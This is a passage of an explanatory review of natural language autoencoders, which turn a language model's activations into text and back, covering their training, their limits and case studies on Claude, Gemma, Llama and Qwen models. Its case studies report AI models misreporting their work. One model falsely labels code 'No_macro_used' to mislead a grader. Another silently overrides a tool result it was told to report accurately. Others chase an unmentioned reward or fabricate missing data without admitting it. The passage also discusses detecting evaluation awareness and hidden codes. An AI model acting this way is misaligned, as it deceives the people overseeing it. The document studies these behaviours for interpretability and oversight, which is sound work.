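The natural language autoencoder (NLA) that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026 reads activations from one layer of a *target model* whose parameters stay fixed. It consists of two models made from copies of the target: a *verbalizer*, which turns an activation into a text explanation, and a *reconstructor*, which turns the explanation back into an activation. Although nobody knows the correct description of an activation, researchers can measure how close the reconstruction is to the original.

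The verbalizer's fixed prompt contains an instruction to describe a vector's content in four or five short snippets and a special token that marks the vector's place. The researchers replace this token's embedding with the activation, and the verbalizer then writes its explanation. It doesn't receive the text that the target model was processing.

The activation therefore enters at the bottom of the verbalizer, although it comes from a higher layer of the target model, about two-thirds of the way up for the main Claude NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescale the activation to a fixed length, much larger than that of a typical embedding. They suspect that this helps it pass through the early layers almost unchanged until it reaches layers that can use it. As a rule of thumb, they choose a length greater than that of about 75% of the target model's activations at the layer the activation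 came from.

The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the NLA reads. For the public NLA that reads layer 41 of Gemma-3-27B, *NLA Models* lists 27 billion parameters for the verbalizer and 19 billion for the reconstructor. The reconstructor receives the explanation inside a second fixed prompt that presents it as a text to summarise. It takes the activation at the last token of this prompt, multiplies it by a learned matrix and adds a learned vector.

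In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain why this last step, a learned transformation, is necessary. The reconstructor's activation at the end of its prompt is that of a model that has just read a description, while the target activation comes from a model reading the original text. These two kinds of activation lie in different regions of the same space, and the transformation maps the first region onto the second.

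### How good is the reconstruction?

If $h$ is the original activation and $\hat h$ the reconstruction, the loss is their average squared distance:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2$$

The average covers many activations and the explanations the verbalizer samples for them. Since both vectors have length 1, the squared distance equals $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. The score therefore depends only on their directions, as Denamganaï (2026) observes in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. The NLA can't recover anything the model encodes in the length of an activation.

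To report results, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Suppose a test set contains just two activations, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Their average is $(0.5, 0.5)$, and the squared distance from each activation to it is 0.5. If the reconstructions are $(0.96, 0.28)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, the squared errors are 0.08 and 0.4, which average 0.24. The FVE is then $1 - 0.24/0.5 = 0.52$. A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0, and one that exactly swapped the two activations would score −3.

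An FVE of 0.7 means that the reconstructions capture 70% of the variation between activations. It doesn't show which 70%, or mean that 70% of the statements in an explanation are true. A fact about a plan or state can be important to the model's next answer and still account for little of the variation. For instance, the topic of a story may change an activation far more than the location of a key does, so an explanation could leave out the key's location and still score well.

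### Training on summaries

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from plain copies of the target model, training was unstable. The verbalizer had never received an activation in place of an embedding, and it produced nonsense. In some early runs, the FVE rose while the text became garbled.

Training therefore begins with a *warm start*. The researchers cut passages off at random points and save the target model's activation at each final token. Claude Opus 4.5 then summarizes each passage. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

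The prompt for the summaries asks Claude for the four or five features that a language model would find most useful for predicting what comes next, ending with the role of the last token. For example, one passage about Korean history breaks off at "in the Annals of the Jos", and the last item of its summary is that the name of the dynasty must be completed. Claude sees only the passage, so it has to guess what the target model represents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. From these summaries, the verbalizer probably learns to write about upcoming text before it receives any reward for accurate reconstruction. This habit may be part of the reason an explanation predicts a rhyme.

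### Training on reconstruction

After the warm start, the two models train together without summaries. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. It reads the verbalizer's explanations, and training adjusts its parameters to bring each reconstruction closer to the original activation.

The verbalizer needs a different method because the reconstruction depends on it only through the words it samples. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use reinforcement learning, with a reward that is higher when the reconstruction error is lower:

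$$r = -\|h-\hat h\|^2$$

For the open models, the researchers sample several explanations of the same activation and compare them. Suppose four explanations give reconstruction errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. The average is 0.4, so training makes explanations like the first two more likely and those like the last two less likely. The reconstructor is treated as fixed during this step, even though it is updated in parallel on the same batch. The researchers also apply a logarithm to the reward, which they added to limit the influence of rare, very large errors. However, they now normalise all activations, and informal tests suggest that the text is better written without the logarithm.

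This reward doesn't require the explanation to be readable, so the two models could develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers subtract a penalty that grows as the verbalizer's next-token probabilities move away from those it had after the warm start, as measured by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. The penalty favours fluent text in the style of the summaries, but it doesn't measure whether the text is true.

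The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. FVE rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so doubling the steps from 1,000 to 2,000 adds about as much as doubling them from 100 to 200. For Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, or about 576 processor-hours. Karvonen and colleagues needed 90 hours on the related H200 processor to train an oracle for a 70-billion-parameter model.

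In *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, Chalnev describes a similar method, developed independently for Qwen3-8B. It also combines a warm start, reinforcement learning and a penalty for drifting away from ordinary text, but its warm start uses LatentQA questions and answers and the prediction of nearby tokens instead of summaries. Chalnev reports an average cosine similarity of around 0.8 between the original and reconstructed activations. For vectors of length 1, a cosine of 0.8 means an FVE of at most 0.6, because the squared error is 0.4 and the variance can't exceed 1.

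### Reading a sequence one position at a time

A standard NLA reads one activation, from one layer at one token position. The activation may hold information about earlier text, but the verbalizer doesn't receive the activations at earlier positions or the explanations it generated for them. To follow a plan or state through a text, researchers have to run the NLA separately at many positions and compare the explanations.

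In the story about Ann and the key, researchers might use the autoencoder to explain the activation at the full stop after each sentence. If the explanations place the key in the red box at first and in the blue box after Ann moves it, this would suggest that the model has updated its record. If none of the explanations mentions a location, the model may look back for it only when a question arrives, or the record may be elsewhere, which is also possible when a probe fails. The verbalizer may also have left the location out because it contributes little to the reconstruction. Since the verbalizer samples its words at random, two explanations of the same activation can differ, so a change from one position to the next is better evidence if it appears in several samples.

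Which positions researchers read can matter a lot. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied NLAs to twelve models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. The explanations named the word at only 14% to 27% of positions, so a single reading would usually have missed it. The NLAs were trained on the models before fine-tuning, which may have made the task harder. However, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that an NLA loses little FVE on a lightly fine-tuned version of its target model, so researchers don't need to train a new one for every version.

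Reading every position takes a lot of compute. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so a 10,000-token transcript would need about five million tokens of explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this about the practical limit. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) describes a public service that offers one layer each of Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. By default, it allows 120 requests an hour with up to 16 tokens each, or 1,920 positions an hour.

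### Reading several layers and positions at once

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave the verbalizer more input. They started with a standard NLA trained only on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B. On six models with secret words, this NLA still named the word more reliably from an early-layer activation than from a layer 24 activation. The signal at layer 24 was apparently weaker or harder to read.

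Their multilayer NLA receives the activations from layers 8 to 35 at one position, each in its own slot in the prompt. The reconstructor rebuilds only layer 24, because rebuilding other layers as well brought no clear benefit. The multilayer NLA recovered the six secret words more often than the standard NLA and did about as well or better on the other tests. *Building better activation oracles* also feeds in more layers, among other changes, and reports marginal gains in capability.

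A further version adds information from earlier positions. It uses a small attention layer to combine all the preceding layer-24 activations into one vector:

$$z_t = \mathrm{softmax}(\tau\,\hat q\,\hat K^{\top})\,V$$

Here $\hat q$ is the current activation, scaled to length 1. One learned matrix turns each earlier activation into a row of $\hat K$, also scaled to length 1, and another turns it into a row of $V$. Earlier positions whose rows in $\hat K$ are more similar to $\hat q$ get more weight, and $z_t$ is the weighted average of the rows of $V$. The learned number $\tau$ controls how much the weights concentrate on the closest matches.

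This version was better at identifying the historical period of a book and about equal on the other tests. Its ability to follow a sequence of changes is limited because shuffling the earlier activations leaves $z_t$ the same. It can show which event came first only if the activations themselves encode their order. The reward also still depends on rebuilding the current activation at layer 24. Bazzani and Mossing note that the verbalizer may leave out useful information from other layers or positions if it doesn't help rebuild that activation.

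A more direct way to supply recent history is to give the verbalizer the activations from 12 consecutive positions in order. Bazzani and Mossing trained two such NLAs to reconstruct only the last activation. The explanations copied much more of the original text, with the longest exact match averaging 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the standard NLA. Copying is an effective way to earn the reward, but it gives no new information to a researcher who already has the transcript. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no explanation, reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the 12-position NLA.

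The last design reduces the number of readings by averaging a window of $w$ positions:

$$\bar h^{(w)}_{t} = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=0}^{w-1}\frac{h_{t-i}}{\|h_{t-i}\|}$$

The verbalizer receives this average for each layer from 8 to 35, and the reconstructor rebuilds the average for layer 24. In training, three-quarters of the examples used a single position and the rest used windows of 4, 16, 64 or 256 positions. Covering a 10,000-token transcript with windows of 64 takes about 157 readings.

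Whether averaging helps depends on how long the information lasts. The secret word appeared mostly in explanations of activations from the start of the model's reply, so wider windows diluted the signal. When a model had invented a fact, explanations were about equally likely to mention it at any position within the invented passage, so wider windows helped until they extended beyond the passage. Training on averages improved recovery of the secret word at wide windows but didn't remove the dilution. Averaging can also misrepresent a state that changes. If the key is in the red box for the first 12 positions of a window and in the blue box for the last four, the old location may dominate the average.

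### When is a probe the better choice?

| | Linear probe | Natural language autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Labels for a property that the researcher chooses | No labels for what the activation contains, but model-written summaries for the warm start |
| Output | A category or a number | Several snippets of English |
| Training cost | Often little data and compute, with hours on one processor for probes that cover the whole vocabulary | Hundreds of processor-hours for a model with 27 billion parameters, plus the warm start |
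| Cost per activation | One weighted sum per label | Up to about 500 generated tokens |
| Error measurement | Accuracy on new labelled examples | FVE for the whole activation, which gives no error rate for individual statements |

Chalnev compared probes with an NLA-like method by having another language model read each description and answer the same yes-or-no question as the probe. The probe did better on every task. At the last token of a text, it identified positive or negative sentiment 88.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the descriptions. For tense, the scores were closer, at 97.5% and 94.5%. For identifying the language of a text, the probe scored 99.5% and the descriptions 50.7%, about the rate for guessing. Training the NLA-like method on multilingual text raised its score to 78.5%. The comparison favours the probes because they were trained on labels for each task, while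 the descriptions had at most 128 tokens to cover everything in the activation.

In another test, Chalnev read the activation just before the answer to a multiplication such as "4 * 7 =". For problems with two-digit answers, the description contained the right first digit 52% of the time and never the exact answer. A linear probe at the same position predicted the first digit correctly every time, so the activation contained information that the description often lacked. If an NLA doesn't mention an intermediate result or the contents of a box, researchers should train a probe for it before they conclude that the model doesn't represent it. An NLA is more useful earlier, when they don't yet know which result or object to label.

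## What have natural language autoencoders shown about plans and tracked facts?

If an NLA explanation mentions a rhyme that the model hasn't written yet, the activation may contain that rhyme. But the verbalizer is also a language model and could have inferred the rhyme from other information in the activation, such as a mention of a carrot. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked most of their case studies by other means, and the strength of the evidence in each case depends mainly on that check.

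### The rabbit couplet in Claude Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the carrot couplet that Lindsey and colleagues had used to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, and used a natural language autoencoder to explain the activation at the line break after "grab it". All five snippets of the explanation mention a rabbit, and several suggest endings such as "He was a hungry rabbit".

Some of the rest of the explanation is wrong. It refers to a heading, "Foolish poetry!", that isn't in the prompt, and it gives "rabbit" as the word just before the line break. Taken literally, it places "rabbit" partly in the text the model has already read. The explanation is good evidence that the activation has something to do with rabbits, but on its own it is poor evidence that the model will end the next line with "rabbit".

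To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited versions into activations $\tilde h_{\text{orig}}$ and $\tilde h_{\text{edit}}$. The researchers then steered with the difference, at the line break only:

$$\Delta = \tilde h_{\text{edit}} - \tilde h_{\text{orig}}, \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

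Here $\alpha$ is the length of the added vector as a fraction of the activation's length. Both versions contain the same invented details, so the subtraction should remove most of the details' influence.

At $\alpha = 0.5$ and above, the line no longer ended in "rabbit". The most common endings were "mouse" and "house", in about equal numbers, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The researchers put the success rate at roughly half. Some completions were odd, including one that read "that of a mouse in a house of a cat" and another with a bracketed note about its own humour.

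The experiment shows that a push towards "mouse" at the line break can change a word several tokens later. It is weaker evidence about whether the model had planned "rabbit". A vector half as long as the activation is a large change, and it might simply promote "mouse" wherever an animal fits. The steered line also doesn't rhyme with "grab it", although the purpose of planning the ending is to make it rhyme. In the example, "starving" also became "ferocious", but both adjectives suit both animals, so this change isn't evidence that the model wrote towards the new ending.

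A stricter test replaced the activation at the line break with the reconstruction of the edited explanation. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using an NLA trained on the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning mechanism. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan in Opus 4.6 may matter most at another layer, be spread over several tokens, or be poorly reconstructed. "Rabbit" is decodable in Opus 4.6, and the evidence that the model causally uses it is moderate, while the evidence for causal use in Haiku is stronger. Neither test measured whether the words in between lead up to the new ending, so they don't show that the representation works as a plan.

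### From "rewarded" to "penalized"

Another editing experiment avoids much of this ambiguity. The researchers added a formula that rewards even answers to the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. The user then asked for a random odd number between 0 and 100. Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number without the formula, but with it the model almost always gave an even one, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward.

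The explanations described even numbers as rewarded, raised the possibility of an alignment test, and treated both odd and even answers as possible. The researchers found that the model strongly encodes the reward at the closing ">" of the tag around the formula. They edited explanations of that activation to say that even numbers were penalized, averaged the difference vectors from five explanations, and added the result at that token only. In ten repetitions with new explanations, the model gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector, and every answer was still a number.

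The "penalty" edit is better evidence than the "mouse" edit because the edited text introduced neither odd numbers nor any particular answer. The "mouse" vector came from a text that repeatedly mentioned mice, so it could have worked by making that word more likely. The altered token in the "penalty" edit also comes before the user's request, so the model had to combine the changed information with the request at later positions. The comparison with a random vector makes it unlikely that the edit worked by disrupting the model in general.

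The vector might have only erased the information about the reward, without making the model treat even numbers as penalized. The user asked for an odd number, and the model gives one whenever the reward is absent, so either explanation fits the result. Asking for any number, odd or even, would help to separate them. If the model then avoided even numbers, that would suggest it represents a penalty, since losing the information about the reward should not make it prefer odd numbers.

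Šekrst and Geld accept that the altered state is causally connected to the choice, but they object to calling it a belief. They argue that a representation of the task instructions, or a disposition towards certain outputs, would respond to the steering in the same way.

The behaviour also changes with small details of the prompt and the size of the reward, and it doesn't appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface. Even so, this is the best causal evidence an NLA has provided so far. The information about the reward is decodable, and the model causally uses it. It is a tracked fact rather than a plan, because the edit changed a rule the model had read, not an answer it was preparing.

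Explanations have also described hidden aims in a less artificial setting. During training, Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, had to complete a task without using macros, which are shortcuts for longer pieces of code. It used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True". The explanations described this as a trick to mislead a grader, though the model's output never mentioned a grader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe no intervention for this case, so it shows at most that the aim can be decoded. Their reading is still plausible, because it is hard to see what other purpose the false label would serve.

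### An answer computed before the tool replied

In audits, Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored surprising results from its tools. In one test, a user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The right answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, even though its system prompt told it to report results accurately.

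The explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and went back to this stored answer instead of using the tool's result. An NLA can plausibly reveal that the model had the answer early, because an activation from before the tool call may contain 491. But a description of a single activation can't establish that the model went back to that answer, because it doesn't show where attention reads from.

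Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore built an attribution graph. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and a feature for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's output. When the model wrote its final answer, it attended to both positions, but more strongly to its own earlier result. The stored answer can be decoded well before the final answer, and the model probably uses it. The graph estimates causal effects from gradients, so suppressing the 91 features and checking whether the model then reports 492 would be a more direct test.

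The explanations also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model registered the discrepancy at that point and hadn't planned to deceive. The timing supports this conclusion, though explanations can omit information contained in earlier activations.

A different method, the Jacobian lens, gave an earlier signal in a similar case. It lists words that an activation tends to promote, and Anthropic researchers used it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). In a transcript where Opus 4.6 silently corrected a tool's wrong output, the lens listed "hiding" before the tool returned its output and "secret" just after. The researchers attribute "hiding" to the system prompt, which presented tool calls as private. Words about concealment can therefore appear early without any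 plan to conceal something.

### "Russian" before a reply in Russian

Early training versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript where the model replied in Russian, the explanations referred to Russian long before the reply, and even before the user mentioned vodka, which might have been a clue. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

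They then searched the explanations for names of languages in five transcripts, which ended in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the language of the coming reply appeared persistently, starting well before the switch, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the verbalizer wasn't just naming foreign languages at random. Comparing these with transcripts where the model kept to English would show how reliably such mentions predict a switch.

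The mentions began before any plausible clue, so the researchers suspected a fault in the training data. They later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. To predict such a reply, a model has to infer the original language from traces in the translation, so training on these examples would reward it for inferring the language early.

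Language models can pick up traces of a writer's first language in English text. Bazzani and Mossing collected English essays by people with nine different first languages and removed those that stated or directly implied the writer's first language. They then asked Qwen3-8B to identify that language from either the essay or NLA explanations of the model's own activations on the essay. The model did better with the explanations for almost every wording of the question. Its activations evidently contain information about the writer's first language that the model doesn't fully use when asked directly.

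None of these checks changed the representation of "Russian". The faulty data explain where the behaviour came from, but not which activations produce it. This matters because a model can represent the name of a language without using that representation to choose the language it writes in. In an experiment from the workspace paper, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, and "Spanish" was among the lens's top words whatever the task. When the task was to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, replacing the representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" changed the answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote in Spanish after the same swap.

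The NLA can thus decode the language of Opus 4.6's upcoming reply from its activations, but no one has tested whether the model causally uses this information. It is also unclear whether the activations represent a fact about the user or the language of the planned reply, since the two always matched.

### Information at one position or over a span

"Russian" recurred over long stretches of text, while a planned rhyme may be readable only at a line break. Bazzani and Mossing's averaging experiments showed a similar contrast. Secret words were readable mainly at the start of a reply, while invented facts were readable throughout the invented passage.

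The invented facts came from 62 clerical tasks, such as looking up an identifier, that couldn't be completed because information was missing. Bazzani and Mossing kept the episodes in which Qwen reliably made up the missing value and didn't admit it. They counted an explanation as successful if it indicated that the information was made up, for example by mentioning "mock license records". Only about 1% of explanations met this standard on transcripts without fabrication.

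These results show that plans and tracked facts can both be decoded, but no intervention tested whether the model uses either. A plan that appears at only one position is easy to miss if researchers read just a few positions or average over many, so it makes sense to read line breaks and the starts of replies individually. For a fact that should persist, repeated mentions across neighbouring positions are more convincing than a single mention.

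### Mathematics without written steps

If a model answers a mathematics problem immediately, any intermediate steps have to take place in its activations. Researchers tested whether the public NLAs for Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B reveal these steps. They gave each model about 900 competition problems, asked for the answer alone, and read the activation at the last position before it. The table shows what AI graders found in the explanations for the 123 easiest problems, of which each model solved 45:

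| Content of the explanation | Gemma, right answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, right answers | Llama, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the model's answer | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| Singles out that answer | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| Hints at steps that could lead to it | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| Contains a fairly coherent line of reasoning | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

One of the best explanations came from a problem about the slope of the line through $(6, 9)$ and $(-1, -5)$. The explanation contained the slope formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer 2, along with some irrelevant numbers such as 1.5.

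The verbalizer may have supplied some of these steps itself. If it can recover the problem and the likely answer from the activation, it can fill in plausible steps between them. Filling in steps is easier when the answer is right, which would explain why the explanations look so much better for right answers. The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write imitation explanations from the problem statements alone. The reconstructor rebuilt the activation about as well from the best of ten imitations as from a real explanation, so good reconstruction doesn't prove that the steps came from the activation.

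The public NLAs are also poor at tracking exact numbers. The researchers varied the price in a problem about cans of soup and compared the activations just before the answer. For both models, and for a smaller Qwen model, the NLA's reconstructions were less accurate than always guessing the average activation. Gemma's NLA picked up some of the difference between the prices, but its other errors were larger.

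One steering result at first looked impressive. Gemma had to find the smallest positive whole number $n$ for which $2^n - 1$ and $2^n + 1$ are both composite (not prime). The answer is 6, but Gemma gave 561, the smallest Carmichael number. Carmichael numbers are composite numbers that pass a common test for primes, and the autoencoder's explanation mentioned them. When the researchers edited this mistake out of the explanation and steered with the difference between the original and edited versions, Gemma answered 6.

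The researchers then tried the method on 65 problems that seemed suitable for it. Steering with a problem's own edited explanation corrected 11 of them, and steering with a vector from another problem chosen at random corrected 10. Disturbing the activation was therefore sometimes enough to correct the answer, regardless of the edit's content. Without this comparison, the Carmichael case would have looked like strong evidence that the explanation had identified the cause of the error. At most, these experiments show that the intermediate steps can be decoded in some cases. They do not provide good evidence that the models use what the explanations describe.

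Training an NLA for longer doesn't necessarily make its explanations more informative. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B for immediate answers to 4,913 problems and had a judge check whether any of five explanations mentioned a plausible method, such as "using Vieta's formula". The score rose early in the NLA's training and then declined, even though reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that the verbalizer replaces information about methods with details that contribute more to the reconstruction. The judge also saw the problem and the answers, so a high score would show that the explanations mentioned a plausible method, not that the model had used it.

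### Swapping a step or a rhyme with the Jacobian lens

The workspace paper offers clearer evidence about intermediate steps. To build the lens for layer $l$, the researchers compute

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right]$$

Here $t'$ is the same position as $t$ or a later one, and the average covers many positions in 1,000 prompts. Multiplying an activation by $J_l$ and applying the model's usual output step gives each word in the vocabulary a score. The lens also gives each word a direction, so researchers can replace one word with another in an activation without changing the rest.

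In one prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with a similar unstated step, such swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

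The "ant" direction might have worked only because it partly overlapped with the direction for "6". To check this, the researchers swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate word took effect in clearly earlier layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model first represents the animal and then uses it to find the number. The model causally uses these steps, and the evidence for this is stronger than any that NLAs have provided for mathematics.

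The lens can also follow a calculation through the layers. For $(4 + 17) \times 2 + 7$, it ranked 21 first about 71% of the way through Opus 4.5's layers. It ranked the next result, 42, first about eight percentage points later, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers. Activation patching confirmed that these were the depths at which the numbers mattered. A standard NLA for a Claude model reads one layer about two-thirds of the way up, so it could easily miss the later steps of such a calculation.

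An NLA might also miss a hidden step because the word directions active at any one time account for at most 10% of the variance in an activation. An explanation could leave them out and still give a good reconstruction, even though they have a large effect on this kind of reasoning.

The lens misses some tracked facts too. When Sonnet 4.5 continued fixed-width text, it broke the lines in about the right places, but no character counts appeared in the lens. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't change the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, counts did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model evidently has the count in both cases, as the earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests, but the lens detects it only when the model has to report it or reason with it.

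The workspace paper also contains a small experiment on planning. Given the first line of a couplet, "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 ended the second with "the coming fight". The lens already showed "fight" at the start of that second line. After the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the ending became "the morning light". The swap changed the word before the rhyme as well, from "coming" to "morning", which leads naturally to "light". "Fight" therefore seems to have served as a plan at least one word before the end of the line.

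This result comes from only one couplet, and the researchers made the swap at every position, including the one where the model produced "coming" or "morning". At that position, the direction for "light" might promote "morning" only because the two words are related. Making the swap only at the line break would better test whether the model formed a plan there.

It is also uncertain how far ahead the lens can detect plans. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) analysed it mathematically in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* and concluded that its output separates into short-horizon predictions and predictions of a few concepts. It may therefore be better at finding a rhyme due later in the same line than a plan for a distant part of a text.

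## How far can the text from a natural language autoencoder be trusted?

The explanation of Opus 4.6's activation in the carrot couplet mentioned a rabbit, but also a heading, "Foolish poetry!", that wasn't in the prompt. A false statement like this, presented as if the verbalizer had read it from the activation, is a *confabulation*. Researchers can catch confabulations about the input by reading the prompt, but they have no such record of the model's plans, so statements about plans need other checks.

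### Which statements tend to be true?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often the explanations for Opus 4.6 were wrong about ordinary text, such as a passage on Korean historical records. Claude Haiku 4.5 listed the checkable claims in each explanation and judged whether the text supported them. Claims about the general theme, such as that the text concerned the Joseon dynasty, were true more often than claims that named a person or gave a quotation. Most false claims were still related to the text, as when one explanation mentioned a chronicle of the dynasty that the passage never referred to.

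Claims that recurred across tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers compared the explanations at the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often a claim from the final token appeared at the earlier ones. This check is less helpful for a rhyme that is readable only at a line break. Researchers can sample several explanations there, but all of them describe the same activation, so a verbalizer that misinterprets it may repeat the mistake.

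The reconstructor is only a weak check on whether a single claim is true. A true claim should help it rebuild the activation, and when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, deleting a true claim did hurt the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one. But the results for individual passages were noisy.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, altered claims instead of deleting them. If $z$ is an explanation and $z_{\neg c}$ is the same text with claim $c$ changed to a false alternative, the test computes

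$$\Delta(c) = \tilde r(z) - \tilde r(z_{\neg c})$$

where $\tilde r$ measures reconstruction on a scale from 0, the level for mismatched activations, to 1, a perfect match. For an NLA released for Qwen2.5-7B, only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims changed the score by more than 0.05. The score survived paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to depend on the gist of the explanation. The 2% is a lower bound, because the test has low sensitivity.

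Longer training doesn't solve the problem. The rate of false claims about the input stayed roughly flat while the Claude NLAs trained, and the quality of the writing declined. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, retrained NLAs for three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. They also tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released. In the table, another language model used only the explanation to answer questions about the text and to pick the true continuation from ten candidates:

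| Target model | Questions about the text | Choice of continuation | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

An explanation can therefore be informative even if most of its claims lack support. The last column may overstate how many claims are false, because the judge compared them only with the text before the activation and could have marked a correct statement about a coming rhyme as unsupported. The studies used different models and judges, so it is unclear why confabulation rose in the open models but not in the Claude models. False claims did not become less common as reconstruction improved in either study.

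All these error rates are for claims about the input text, and nobody knows the rate for claims about a model's reasoning. Šekrst and Geld suggest treating the measured rate as a minimum for claims that researchers can't check. That is a sensible precaution, though the true rate for those claims could be higher or lower than the measured one.

### Can a text identify an activation without explaining it?

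Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction tests the wrong thing. They imagine an explanation that lists apologetic words, such as "sorry", that activate a state, and also says the state's purpose is to break bad news gently. The list alone may be enough for the reconstructor to produce the right activation. If so, deleting the stated purpose, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, might hardly change the reconstruction score. Similarly, "a verse about a rabbit" and "the model plans to end the next line with 'rabbit'" might lead to nearly the same reconstruction, though only the second describes a plan.

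Denamganaï proves a more general version of this point. Let $V$ be the verbalizer, $R$ the reconstructor, and $\sigma$ a rule that exchanges texts one for one, for example by swapping "rabbit" and "mouse" wherever they occur. If the verbalizer applies the rule and the reconstructor reverses it, then

$$(R \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ V) = R \circ V$$

The reconstructions are identical, but every explanation about rabbits is now about mice. The warm start and the penalty for unusual text make such a swap unlikely in practice, so the proof shows a limit on what the score can guarantee rather than how trained NLAs behave. Denamganaï also describes a more realistic case, in which Zhang and Turner warm-started an NLA on implausible explanations. Its FVE was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a standard NLA, but judges found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, against 7.6% for the standard NLA.

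The steering experiments partly answer the objection. Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" or "rewarded" to "penalized" in an explanation produced vectors that changed what Opus 4.6 wrote, so those words correspond to directions that affect the model. Šekrst and Geld accept this but reply that the evidence about the state's role comes from steering, and that a wrong description that picked out the same region would have had just as high a reconstruction score. They seem right that a successful intervention is a reason to trust an explanation more, while a high reconstruction score adds little.

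The "mouse" edit also doesn't isolate the claim about a plan, because it changed every mention of a rabbit. An explanation that described only a verse about rabbits could have produced a similar vector. A better test would change only the statement about how the next line ends.

The same difficulty arises when NLAs are used to detect whether a model internally registers that someone is testing it. NLA explanations mentioned an evaluation in 4% of ordinary coding transcripts, and in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same. The activations evidently contain something that distinguishes tests from ordinary use. But as Šekrst and Geld point out, the same pattern would appear if the model represented only that a prompt looks artificial, without any belief that it is being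 tested.

### Could the explanation contain a hidden code?

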